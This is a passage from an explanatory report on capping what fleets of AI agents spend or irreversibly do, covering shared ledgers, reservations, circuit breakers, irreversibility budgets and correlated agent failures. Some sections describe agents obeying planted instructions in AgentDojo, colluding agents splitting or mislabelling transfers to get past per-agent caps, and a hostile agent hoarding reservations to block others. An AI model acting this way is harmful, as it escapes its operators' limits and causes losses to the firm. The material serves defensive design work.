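2. The ledger checks that the balance covers this amount and deducts it, as one operation that no other agent can interrupt.
3. The agent carries out the action.
4. The agent confirms the actual cost, and the ledger returns the difference.
5. If the action never started, the agent cancels and the ledger returns everything.

In the 60-dollar example, A reserves 40 dollars and the balance immediately falls to 20. The ledger then rejects B's request for 40. If A's purchase costs only 32 dollars, the ledger returns the other 8 and the balance rises to 28. A reservation would also have prevented the 56,000-token overrun, if the provider enforced a maximum length for each call.

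That maximum is hard to estimate. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method set aside a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and an average of 6.2 times. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand reduced this to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added about one to two seconds to every call. The method also fails for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover.

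The caution prevents some useful work near the end of a budget. In a trial with a five-cent cap, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. At that average cost, about 27 tasks would have fit under the cap.

A programmer can still forget the reservation, and the code will look correct. Khan therefore wrote the budget in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that a value has only one owner. An agent can pass such a budget on or split it, but it can't keep a copy, and a program that lets two agents use the same unprotected balance doesn't compile. This guards against mistakes within one program but doesn't help when the agents run on different machines.

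### Lost replies, crashes and split networks

Agents on different machines have to send messages to reserve, pay and confirm, and those messages can get lost. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator has a budget of two payments and allots one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. After a while the coordinator concludes that A has failed, takes back A's allowance and gives it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although their allowances never added up to more than two.

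However long the coordinator waits, it can't tell a request that never arrived from one that succeeded but whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang therefore never treat a timeout as a reason to cancel. Once a request may have been sent, they quarantine the money for it until the receiver sends one of two signed documents. If it sends a receipt, the actual cost is recorded as spent and the rest is released. If it sends a statement that it didn't accept the request and never will, all the money is released. Before signing that statement, the receiver has to block all requests issued under the old allowance, so that the statement stays true. If neither document arrives, the money stays in quarantine or the administrator writes it off permanently.

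At any moment, the money available, in transit between agents, reserved, quarantined, spent and written off must add up to the original budget. For example, a 2,500-dollar budget might consist of 1,400 dollars available, 100 in transit, 200 reserved, 50 quarantined, 700 spent and 50 written off. A system that counted only the 700 dollars as used would give agents money that might still be needed for late payments.

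Duplicate messages are easier to handle. If the network delivers a message returning 8 dollars twice, a ledger that doesn't check for duplicates adds 16 dollars. Zhu and Wang give every operation a permanent number, and a ledger or receiver that gets the same number again repeats its earlier answer without acting. The numbers alone don't protect the budget, because two payments with different numbers can still draw on the same dollar.

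To handle crashes safely, the software saves the reservation to disk, marks it as sent, and only then sends the request. After a restart, it can cancel any reservation without the mark and must ask the receiver about the others. If the crash came after the mark but before the request was sent, the money stays locked unnecessarily until the receiver answers. Sending the request first would be worse, because a crash could leave a payment that isn't recorded in the ledger.

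In a network partition, some machines can't reach others. If each side has a copy of the balance showing one dollar left and must answer its agents immediately, both sides can approve a one-dollar purchase. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both immediate approval on each side and a correct total. The software can refuse purchases until the connection returns, or divide the budget beforehand so that each side spends only its own share.

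They checked the design with software that explores possible sequences of events, and tested it by deliberately crashing two programs that shared a small database. The design preserved the budget in every case they tried, but they did not run it in a working business. The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a gateway that enforces the maximum charge and issues trustworthy receipts. If a receiver can't do that, some uncertain payments will be permanently written off.

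### A strict check or a fast one

Microsoft's TokenOps, an open-source tool for controlling what agents spend, had a simpler version of the problem. Its developers gave a research agent and a summarising agent a shared $2 budget for one run, meaning one task from the first model call to the last. The agents ran in separate processes and each counted its own spending from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The developers moved the count into one ledger that both agents use. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps can now shorten the answer or stop the run.

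In its strict setting, TokenOps reads the ledger before each call, which takes a trip across the network if the ledger is on another machine. By default, it reads a local copy and sends the true cost to the ledger just after the call. This is faster, but the copy may be out of date. Suppose agents have spent $1.95 of a $2 budget, and ten of them each see 5 cents left. If all ten make a 5-cent call, the total reaches $2.45. The possible excess grows with the number of agents working at once and the cost of each call, so the default setting suits many cheap calls better than a few expensive purchases. Even the strict setting can allow overspending unless the ledger reserves the money in the same operation as the read.

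In 27 trials, Microsoft's controls reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The trials tested all the controls together, including switching to cheaper models and breaking loops, so they don't show how much the shared ledger contributed.

Microsoft also explains that a gateway that counts by access key can miss a runaway task, because one run may use several keys, providers and machines, so its requests look unrelated at the gateway. TokenOps attaches a run identifier to every call, which works like the resource container's label. It has the same weakness as the labels in Cloudflare's gateway. If a sub-agent loses the identifier on its way to another service, its usage no longer counts toward the budget.

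### Separate roots and stranded money

A shared budget covers only agents descended from the same root, which is the first agent or account to receive the money. If the company gives each of its fifty purchasing agents 50 dollars to share with its sub-agents, total spending can't exceed 2,500 dollars, however many sub-agents they start. But an employee who launches a fifty-first agent raises that limit by 50 dollars. The company can prevent this by putting all its agents under one departmental budget. A supplier doesn't control how its customers launch agents, so it can't do this and needs an organisation-wide quota like those OpenAI and Anthropic use.

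Work can also move between root agents, as when one agent handed its findings to another in the Hugging Face incident. A budget shared by each root agent and its sub-agents would have counted those two agents separately.

Within the tree, the main problem is that one agent can hold money another needs. With fixed shares of 50 dollars, most purchasing agents leave money unspent while a few are refused orders that money could have covered. A single pool of 2,500 dollars avoids this, but one agent stuck in a loop can empty it unless each agent also has its own cap, and every purchase requires access to the ledger.

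The company could also hand out the pool in instalments. If each agent draws 10 dollars at a time, the fifty agents hold at most 500 dollars between them, and spending the full 2,500 takes about 250 requests to the ledger. With instalments of 1 dollar, they hold at most 50 dollars but make about 2,500 requests. Larger instalments also let agents keep buying for longer when a network failure cuts them off from the ledger.

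## Limits on the total effect of many agents

A firm can limit the total its purchasing agents spend by putting them all under one budget, but spending is only a rough measure of harm. A mistaken order costs almost nothing if the supplier will cancel it for free, while a mistaken three-year contract could cost the firm the full price. Other agents can do damage without spending anything, for example by deleting records or emailing private data to the wrong customers.

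Some researchers therefore propose limiting the agents' combined effects. The firm sets a ceiling on the money at risk, the records deleted or the messages sent. Software totals these effects across all the firm's agents and blocks any action that would push the total past the ceiling. A hundred agents sending 100 messages each count the same as one agent sending 10,000, so spreading the activity across agents doesn't evade the limit.

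The most detailed study is *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), which adds up the irreversible consequences of actions across agents. Its main results are simulated, and no business has run the system. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already used the name "irreversibility budget" for a limit on military agents. Each agent keeps a running total of the irreversible consequences of its actions, and a person must reauthorise the agent when its total reaches a ceiling set by its commander. This limit uses a better unit of measurement, but it still applies to each agent separately.

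### Charging for the loss that would remain

Every action with consequences outside the firm's own software uses up some of the budget. The amount used is the loss that would remain after the firm had cancelled, refunded or repaired whatever it could. If an agent deletes a folder, the remaining loss is at most a day's work when the firm backs the folder up every night, and the whole folder when there is no backup.

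Nobody knows the remaining loss in advance, so the software charges its 95th percentile to the budget, an amount that the actual loss exceeds in 5 percent of cases. In the simulation, the firm recovers three quarters of a purchase's value on average, but the share varies, and the 95th percentile of the loss is 52 percent of the purchase's value. A 15,000-dollar purchase therefore uses 7,800 dollars of the budget, although the average loss on it is 3,750 dollars.

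Charging this way would let the firm buy about 480,000 dollars' worth of goods on a budget of 250,000 dollars, instead of the 250,000 dollars' worth it could buy if every purchase counted at full price. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, charging by type allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the full price, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that used one average rate for everything. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

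An agent that an attacker controls would understate its own charges, so separate software sets them. The software identifies the type of action from the tool the agent calls and the service it contacts, and later checks the receipt. If it doesn't recognise the action, it charges the highest rate that might apply. It reserves the amount before the action goes ahead, as in the reserve, confirm and cancel cycle of a shared budget, and checks the limits for the agent, its workflow and the firm all at once.

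### One price alert and fifty buyers

The simulated firm has fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent can spend up to 50,000 dollars per order and has a limit on how often it can order. The firm accepts up to 250,000 dollars at risk in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps. Normally the fifty agents together propose about one purchase every forty steps. Then a supplier's prices jump, all the agents receive the alert, and for the next fifty steps each is a hundred times as likely to buy. These rates imply about 125 purchases during the burst and 24 in the rest of the day.

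Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the day 300 times under each kind of limit. With only the individual caps, every order was within its cap, but the firm's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. No agent had split an order or passed on its work. When the agents shared one account, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times the tolerance, or about $120,000.

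The figure of 0.48 follows from the charges. A full account holds 250,000 dollars of charges, and the average loss is 25 cents for every 52 cents charged. The simulation therefore confirms that the account works if the charges are right, but it doesn't test whether a real firm would set them correctly.

Under individual caps, the overshoot grew in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but the overshoot was 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or about 12 million dollars, with 1,000. However, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the tolerance at 250,000 dollars for every fleet size, and a firm with a thousand purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger overshoot. If the tolerance had grown with the fleet, the overshoot would have stayed near 2.4 times the tolerance at every size. The 48-fold overshoot is mainly the result of adding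 agents without revisiting the limits.

Smaller individual limits would again be too tight. An equal share of the 250,000 dollars is 5,000 dollars per agent, which is less than the 7,800-dollar charge for a typical purchase.

### Stopping after the loss

A circuit breaker is a simpler kind of aggregate limit. It leaves the agents unrestricted until total losses reach a threshold, then stops all of them. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading after sharp price falls.

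| Control in the simulation | Average loss, as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Individual caps only | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses at once | 1.03 |
| Shared account that reserves in advance | 0.48 |

With a delay of fifty steps, the breaker hardly helps because the burst also lasts fifty steps. The agents have placed almost all their orders before the first losses from the burst reach the breaker. Even without a delay, it acts only once the losses have reached the tolerance, so the last purchase can take the total slightly over. Real losses often take days to appear, since a firm may not learn that a supplier won't take goods back until it tries to return them.

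Breakers suit harms that build up slowly or are reversible. Reid and colleagues recommend combining them with mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect. If each purchase in the simulation became final only after fifty steps, a breaker that counted pending orders could cancel them in time. It would then work much like a reservation, but it would slow every purchase.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove that no amount of monitoring or intervention while agents are running can reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster. The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because it takes as given that such controls cannot intercept an irreversible action before it happens. That assumption is reasonable for a circuit breaker triggered by losses, but not for an account that refuses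 a payment before it goes out. They still have a point about the worst cases, since if a single action could ruin the firm, the safest course is to give no agent permission to take it.

### Splitting a transfer and pacing a campaign

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated a group of agents that tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into orders under the $50,000 cap. Under the individual caps, the agents moved the whole sum, and average losses rose from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance. Under the shared account, they moved $459,000 however finely they split the orders, because each dollar used the same 52 cents of the budget.

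The charges on the remaining 459,000 dollars come to about 239,000 dollars, nearly the whole day's budget. The rise from 2.4 to 3.9 implies that the firm recovers three quarters of the attackers' transfers, as it does with ordinary purchases. It would probably recover much less from a thief. If it charged 52 cents per dollar but recovered nothing, it would lose the full 459,000 dollars, 1.8 times its tolerance.

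An attacker can also spread the activity over time. Budgets have to refill, or the firm would eventually have to stop buying. In a simulated campaign paced over three periods, the renewed budgets let through 72 percent of what the attackers attempted. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a second, longer-term ceiling of 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either stopped ordinary work or made no difference.

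This problem is hard to fix by adjusting the limits. Routine purchases use about 85 percent of each period's budget, or about 2.55 budgets over three periods, and the period limits already cap the total at 3. A longer-term ceiling has to fall between those numbers to restrain a campaign without stopping normal purchases. A firm whose routine purchases used only a third of its budget would have much more room to set one. A firm without that room has to identify the campaign by something other than size, such as a new supplier that keeps receiving orders.

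### When the charges are wrong

The account guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. If the charges are too low, losses can exceed the budget without anything unusual appearing in the account.

| What goes wrong | Share of runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Every charge is half what it should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' transfers are mislabelled as refundable | 77% |
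| The firm recovers 25% instead of 75% during the burst | 59% |
| The same, but the software raises its charges after 5 steps | 39% |

Halving the charges has nearly the same effect as doubling the budget, which led to an overshoot in up to 33 percent of runs. At half the original rate, the software charges 26 cents per dollar of purchases, just above the average loss of 25 cents. When the budget is used up, the average loss is therefore just under the tolerance, and chance pushes about a third of the runs over it.

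Charges that are too high block too many purchases. At four times the correct level, only 5 percent of the proposed purchases by value went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler still recommend erring on the high side, because people notice blocked purchases and complain, whereas charges that are too low go unnoticed until they cause losses.

Mislabelling let the colluding agents move about $1 million instead of $459,000. The remedy is to take the label from the tool and the receipt instead of from the agent, but somebody still has to list the tools and how much each one counts against the limit. If that list records bank transfers as refundable because the bank sometimes reverses one, every transfer will count for too little, even if nobody attacks the system.

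Losses that rise together are harder to deal with. A firm can usually return goods to a supplier or resell them. But if fifty agents have all overbought because of the same alert, and other firms have too, suppliers may refuse returns and resale prices may collapse. In the simulation, this raises the average loss on a $15,000 purchase from $3,750 to $11,250, while the software still charges $7,800.

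Raising the charges when a burst begins helps only if the software detects the burst almost immediately. A detector with a ten-step delay was no better than none. The account normally admits about 14 percent of the burst, or roughly 18 purchases. At 2.5 purchases a step, these arrive within about seven steps, so the agents have used up the budget at the old charges before the detector responds. The software could instead charge more from the start for purchases that share a likely trigger, such as all orders for the same material, but this would reduce what the firm could buy on an ordinary day.

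Even without any mistakes, a budget based on the 95th-percentile loss can also miss large risks. Suppose an action has a 4 percent chance of losing a million dollars and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so agents could take it a hundred times without using any of the budget, although the total expected loss would be 4 million dollars. Using expected shortfall, which averages the worst 5 percent of cases, would count 800,000 dollars against the budget each time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that expected shortfall is sounder, but they chose the percentile because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate.

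### Ordinary work after a burst

A budget equal to the tolerance let through all the routine purchases made before the alert. But the agents that rushed to buy steel at noon used up what was left, and the software refused routine orders, such as one for printer paper that afternoon, until the next period.

The account also accepts purchases in the order they arrive, so the 14 percent of the burst that gets through comes from the fastest agents, not necessarily those with the greatest need. If the price alert correctly predicted a rise, the firm might have wanted many of the other purchases too.

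Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested letting a supervisor approve up to fifty further actions in a period. This raised the share of work completed after the burst to 93 percent and added 75,000 dollars of exposure. Since the shared account averaged losses of about 120,000 dollars, the firm would probably have stayed below 250,000 in total. But their count of overshoots leaves out approved losses, so it can't be used to detect a supervisor who approves too much. Fifty approvals is also a lot for one person, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment became much less careful after that many prompts.

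Separate allowances for different kinds of work would help in a simpler way. The firm could reserve a fifth of the budget for routine orders, and agents could not spend that money in response to an alert. Some of it would go unused on quiet days, as happens when a shared budget is split into fixed shares.

### How often agents act together

The simulation assumes that one alert can make fifty agents buy at once. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks, and AgentDojo tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

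One study used 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as a fleet. It recorded whether each agent paid, refunded, deleted, updated, sent or created something, then shuffled these actions among the tasks to estimate how much agreement chance would produce. Agents with the same task agreed more than in the shuffled data, by as much as 198 standard deviations. The agreement is therefore not due to chance, but this figure doesn't measure its strength, because even weak agreement gives a large number when there is enough data. Agents with the same task would also be expected to act alike.

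The AgentDojo result is closer to the price alert, because the agents had different tasks and shared only one planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84 percent of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same kind of action, with a low of 48 percent. However, two agents that sent entirely different emails would count as agreeing, since both had "sent" something. The runs also don't show whether losses would rise together, which was the more damaging problem in the simulation.

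Agents that make the same mistake at the same time can cause much larger losses in a day than agents that fail independently, even if the average loss is the same. Suppose each of fifty agents has a 10 percent chance of losing 20,000 dollars on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, they lose 100,000 dollars on an average day, and more than 200,000 dollars on only about one day in a hundred. If they all make the same mistake at once, they lose a million dollars on one day in ten, on average, and nothing on the other days. A firm that had prepared for a loss of 200,000 dollars would then be 800,000 dollars short. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that a firm should treat only the independent part of the risk as spread across its agents, and count the shared part in full however many agents it has.

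Running different models may not make agents independent. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. If these leftovers have a variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average of N models is:

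(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable pairs of models were more alike, while pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. The capability trend is based on only seven models and could easily change.

In simulated markets, agreement among language models did no harm when the models were right, and prices stayed closer to true value as the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those of a market with only random traders. A supplier's false price alert could presumably have a similar effect on purchasing agents.

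Agents can also copy one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) let agents see what others had recommended and measured how far their choices moved from their independent judgement. When the influence was weak, the agents moved about nine times as far as people had in an earlier experiment on music downloads, and when it was strong, about four times as far. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Nagaraj and Lee cite contrary evidence from Hansen and Lee (2025), who ran language models through a classic experiment on financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. A trader with a stated probability to rely on may have less reason to copy than someone choosing among songs, which could explain part of the difference between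 the studies.

Limits on individual agents can cause many of them to act at once. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that agents with similar strategies may trigger their stop-loss orders at the same time. These orders sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. Each one limits a single agent's loss, but together they drive the price down further.

### Using up the pool on purpose

When agents share one limit, heavy use by some can also stop the others. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of requests to an outside service. Each agent benefits from making another request whenever it helps with its own task, so the team uses up the allowance early, and even the agents that made few requests have to stop. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. In most rounds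 the models quickly depleted the resource, although they could have sustained it.

A hostile agent could deliberately reserve most of a shared budget to block other agents. In the simulated firm, nine orders of 50,000 dollars would reserve 234,000 dollars of the budget and leave 16,000 for everyone else. The agent wouldn't need to complete the orders, because each reservation stops other agents from using the money until the reservation expires. Short expiry times limit the damage, but the agent can keep making new reservations. A circuit breaker has the same weakness, since someone who knows its threshold can trip the breaker to halt a competitor's agents. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds secret, but this also makes it harder for honest users to plan.

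The usual remedy is to cap the share of the budget that each agent or group can use. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler capped each agent at 5 percent, the colluding agents moved 200,000 dollars instead of 459,000. In another test, a misbehaving workflow cut the work completed by its neighbour to 48 percent. Capping each workflow at 60 percent of the budget raised that figure to 89 percent.

These shares are themselves per-agent limits, so they have the weakness that the total was meant to remove. Twenty agents with 5 percent each can use up the whole budget. The firm's total stayed within its limit even against forty colluding agents, because adding agents changes who gets the budget but not its size. A 5 percent share also allows only 12,500 dollars of charges, enough for a purchase of about 24,000 dollars, so an honest agent could no longer place the 50,000-dollar orders that its cap allows.

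The problem is worse for a supplier whose customers are strangers. If it accepts at most 1,000 orders a day from all agents, a competitor could place 1,000 small orders each morning and shut out everyone else. If the supplier allows each customer twenty orders, the competitor needs fifty customer accounts, and the supplier has to find out which accounts belong to the same customer. A fee per order would make the attack more expensive but might not stop a rich competitor.

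A service can accept the risk that a total limit will shut out some customers when exceeding it would do much more harm. If its warehouse can safely handle at most 1,000 orders, turning away a few customers is better than having an accident. If the figure is only a guess about fair use, the service would do better to limit each customer and let the total vary.

### Totals across platforms

A firm can keep one combined record of all its agents' actions, even if they run on several companies' platforms, provided those actions all pass through the firm's own software. Nobody is in a position to do this when the agents belong to many firms. Reid and colleagues give the example of shopping agents in a market with a few energy suppliers. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it on the same day. The supplier raises its price to cope, the agents all move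 to the next supplier, and the cycle repeats. Each customer has switched only once or twice, and each platform sees only its own customers' agents.

Early evidence suggests that AI agents could cause large shifts in demand. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites experiments in which shopping agents concentrated demand on a few products, and in which a new version of the model substantially changed sellers' market shares. A supplier could therefore see a surge in demand because an AI company updated its model.

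In share trading, a 2010 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) partly addresses this problem. It covers brokers that give customers direct electronic access to an exchange. The rule, as LegalFix reproduces it, requires the broker to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker". The broker therefore adds up each customer's orders, and its own exposure to all its customers, before any order reaches the exchange. It must also catch likely errors, such as duplicate orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of someone who enters 2 shares at 2,000 dollars instead of 2,000 shares at 2 dollars.

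The SEC refused to let customers run these checks for their brokers, because a customer that did so "would be policing itself". Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do not let the agents set charges, for the same reason. They cite such checks as a precedent but note that a broker deals with one known unit, money or shares, whereas an agent fleet can also delete data or disclose secrets. A firm could keep a separate total for each kind of harm, though their simulation tested only money.

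A rule requiring a check doesn't guarantee that the check works. In 2012, two years after the SEC adopted the rule, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty program. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which recounts the loss, proposes requiring software to prove mathematically that an AI agent's order is within its limits before sending it. A proof about the size of each order would not limit the total unless the proof also had to cover the running total.

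Each broker also sets thresholds only for the orders it handles, so a customer with accounts at three brokers has three thresholds. Position limits on futures cover all the positions a trader controls, wherever they are held, but they still apply to each trader separately and would allow a hundred unrelated traders to sell at once.

Supervisors have only begun to consider the combined effect of many agents. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on banks' use of models leaves generative and agentic AI outside its definition of a model, although broader duties to manage risk may still apply. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, recommends monitoring agents in finance and payments and working out the thresholds at which their activity becomes a risk to the whole system. A regulator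 would need such thresholds to set a limit on total activity.

Stopping agents across platforms would be harder than counting them. Reid and colleagues think the individual measures are well understood, since exchanges already halt trading and software registries withdraw faulty releases. But no standards body has brought operators together to make these measures work across platforms, and it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents over a false alarm.

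A count across platforms would need less identification than a limit on each principal, because each platform would only have to report its own agents' total activity, without naming anyone. The platforms would still have to avoid counting one payment three times when it passes through an agent platform, a card network and a bank.

Daily reports would be too slow to catch a burst that lasts minutes. The platforms could instead divide the total in advance. For example, five platforms sharing a $10 million ceiling might each get $2 million and enforce that limit alone. Somebody would have to decide the shares, and a growing platform would ask for more while a shrinking one left its share unused. Unless membership were compulsory, a platform could refuse to join and take the others' customers by offering agents no limit.

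The total effect of many agents is easiest to count where their actions converge. The energy suppliers can limit how many customers they accept in a day, and a bank can slow withdrawals from its own accounts without knowing which platform sent the request. Nagaraj and Lee propose a measure that needs no running count. Since much of the danger comes from many firms depending on the same model, they would have each firm record which models, prompts, tools and credentials its agents share, and would limit that dependence before anything goes wrong. Their analysis suggests this would not be enough, because agents on different models could still move together if they copied one another more under stress. They call this increase in copying a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it yet.
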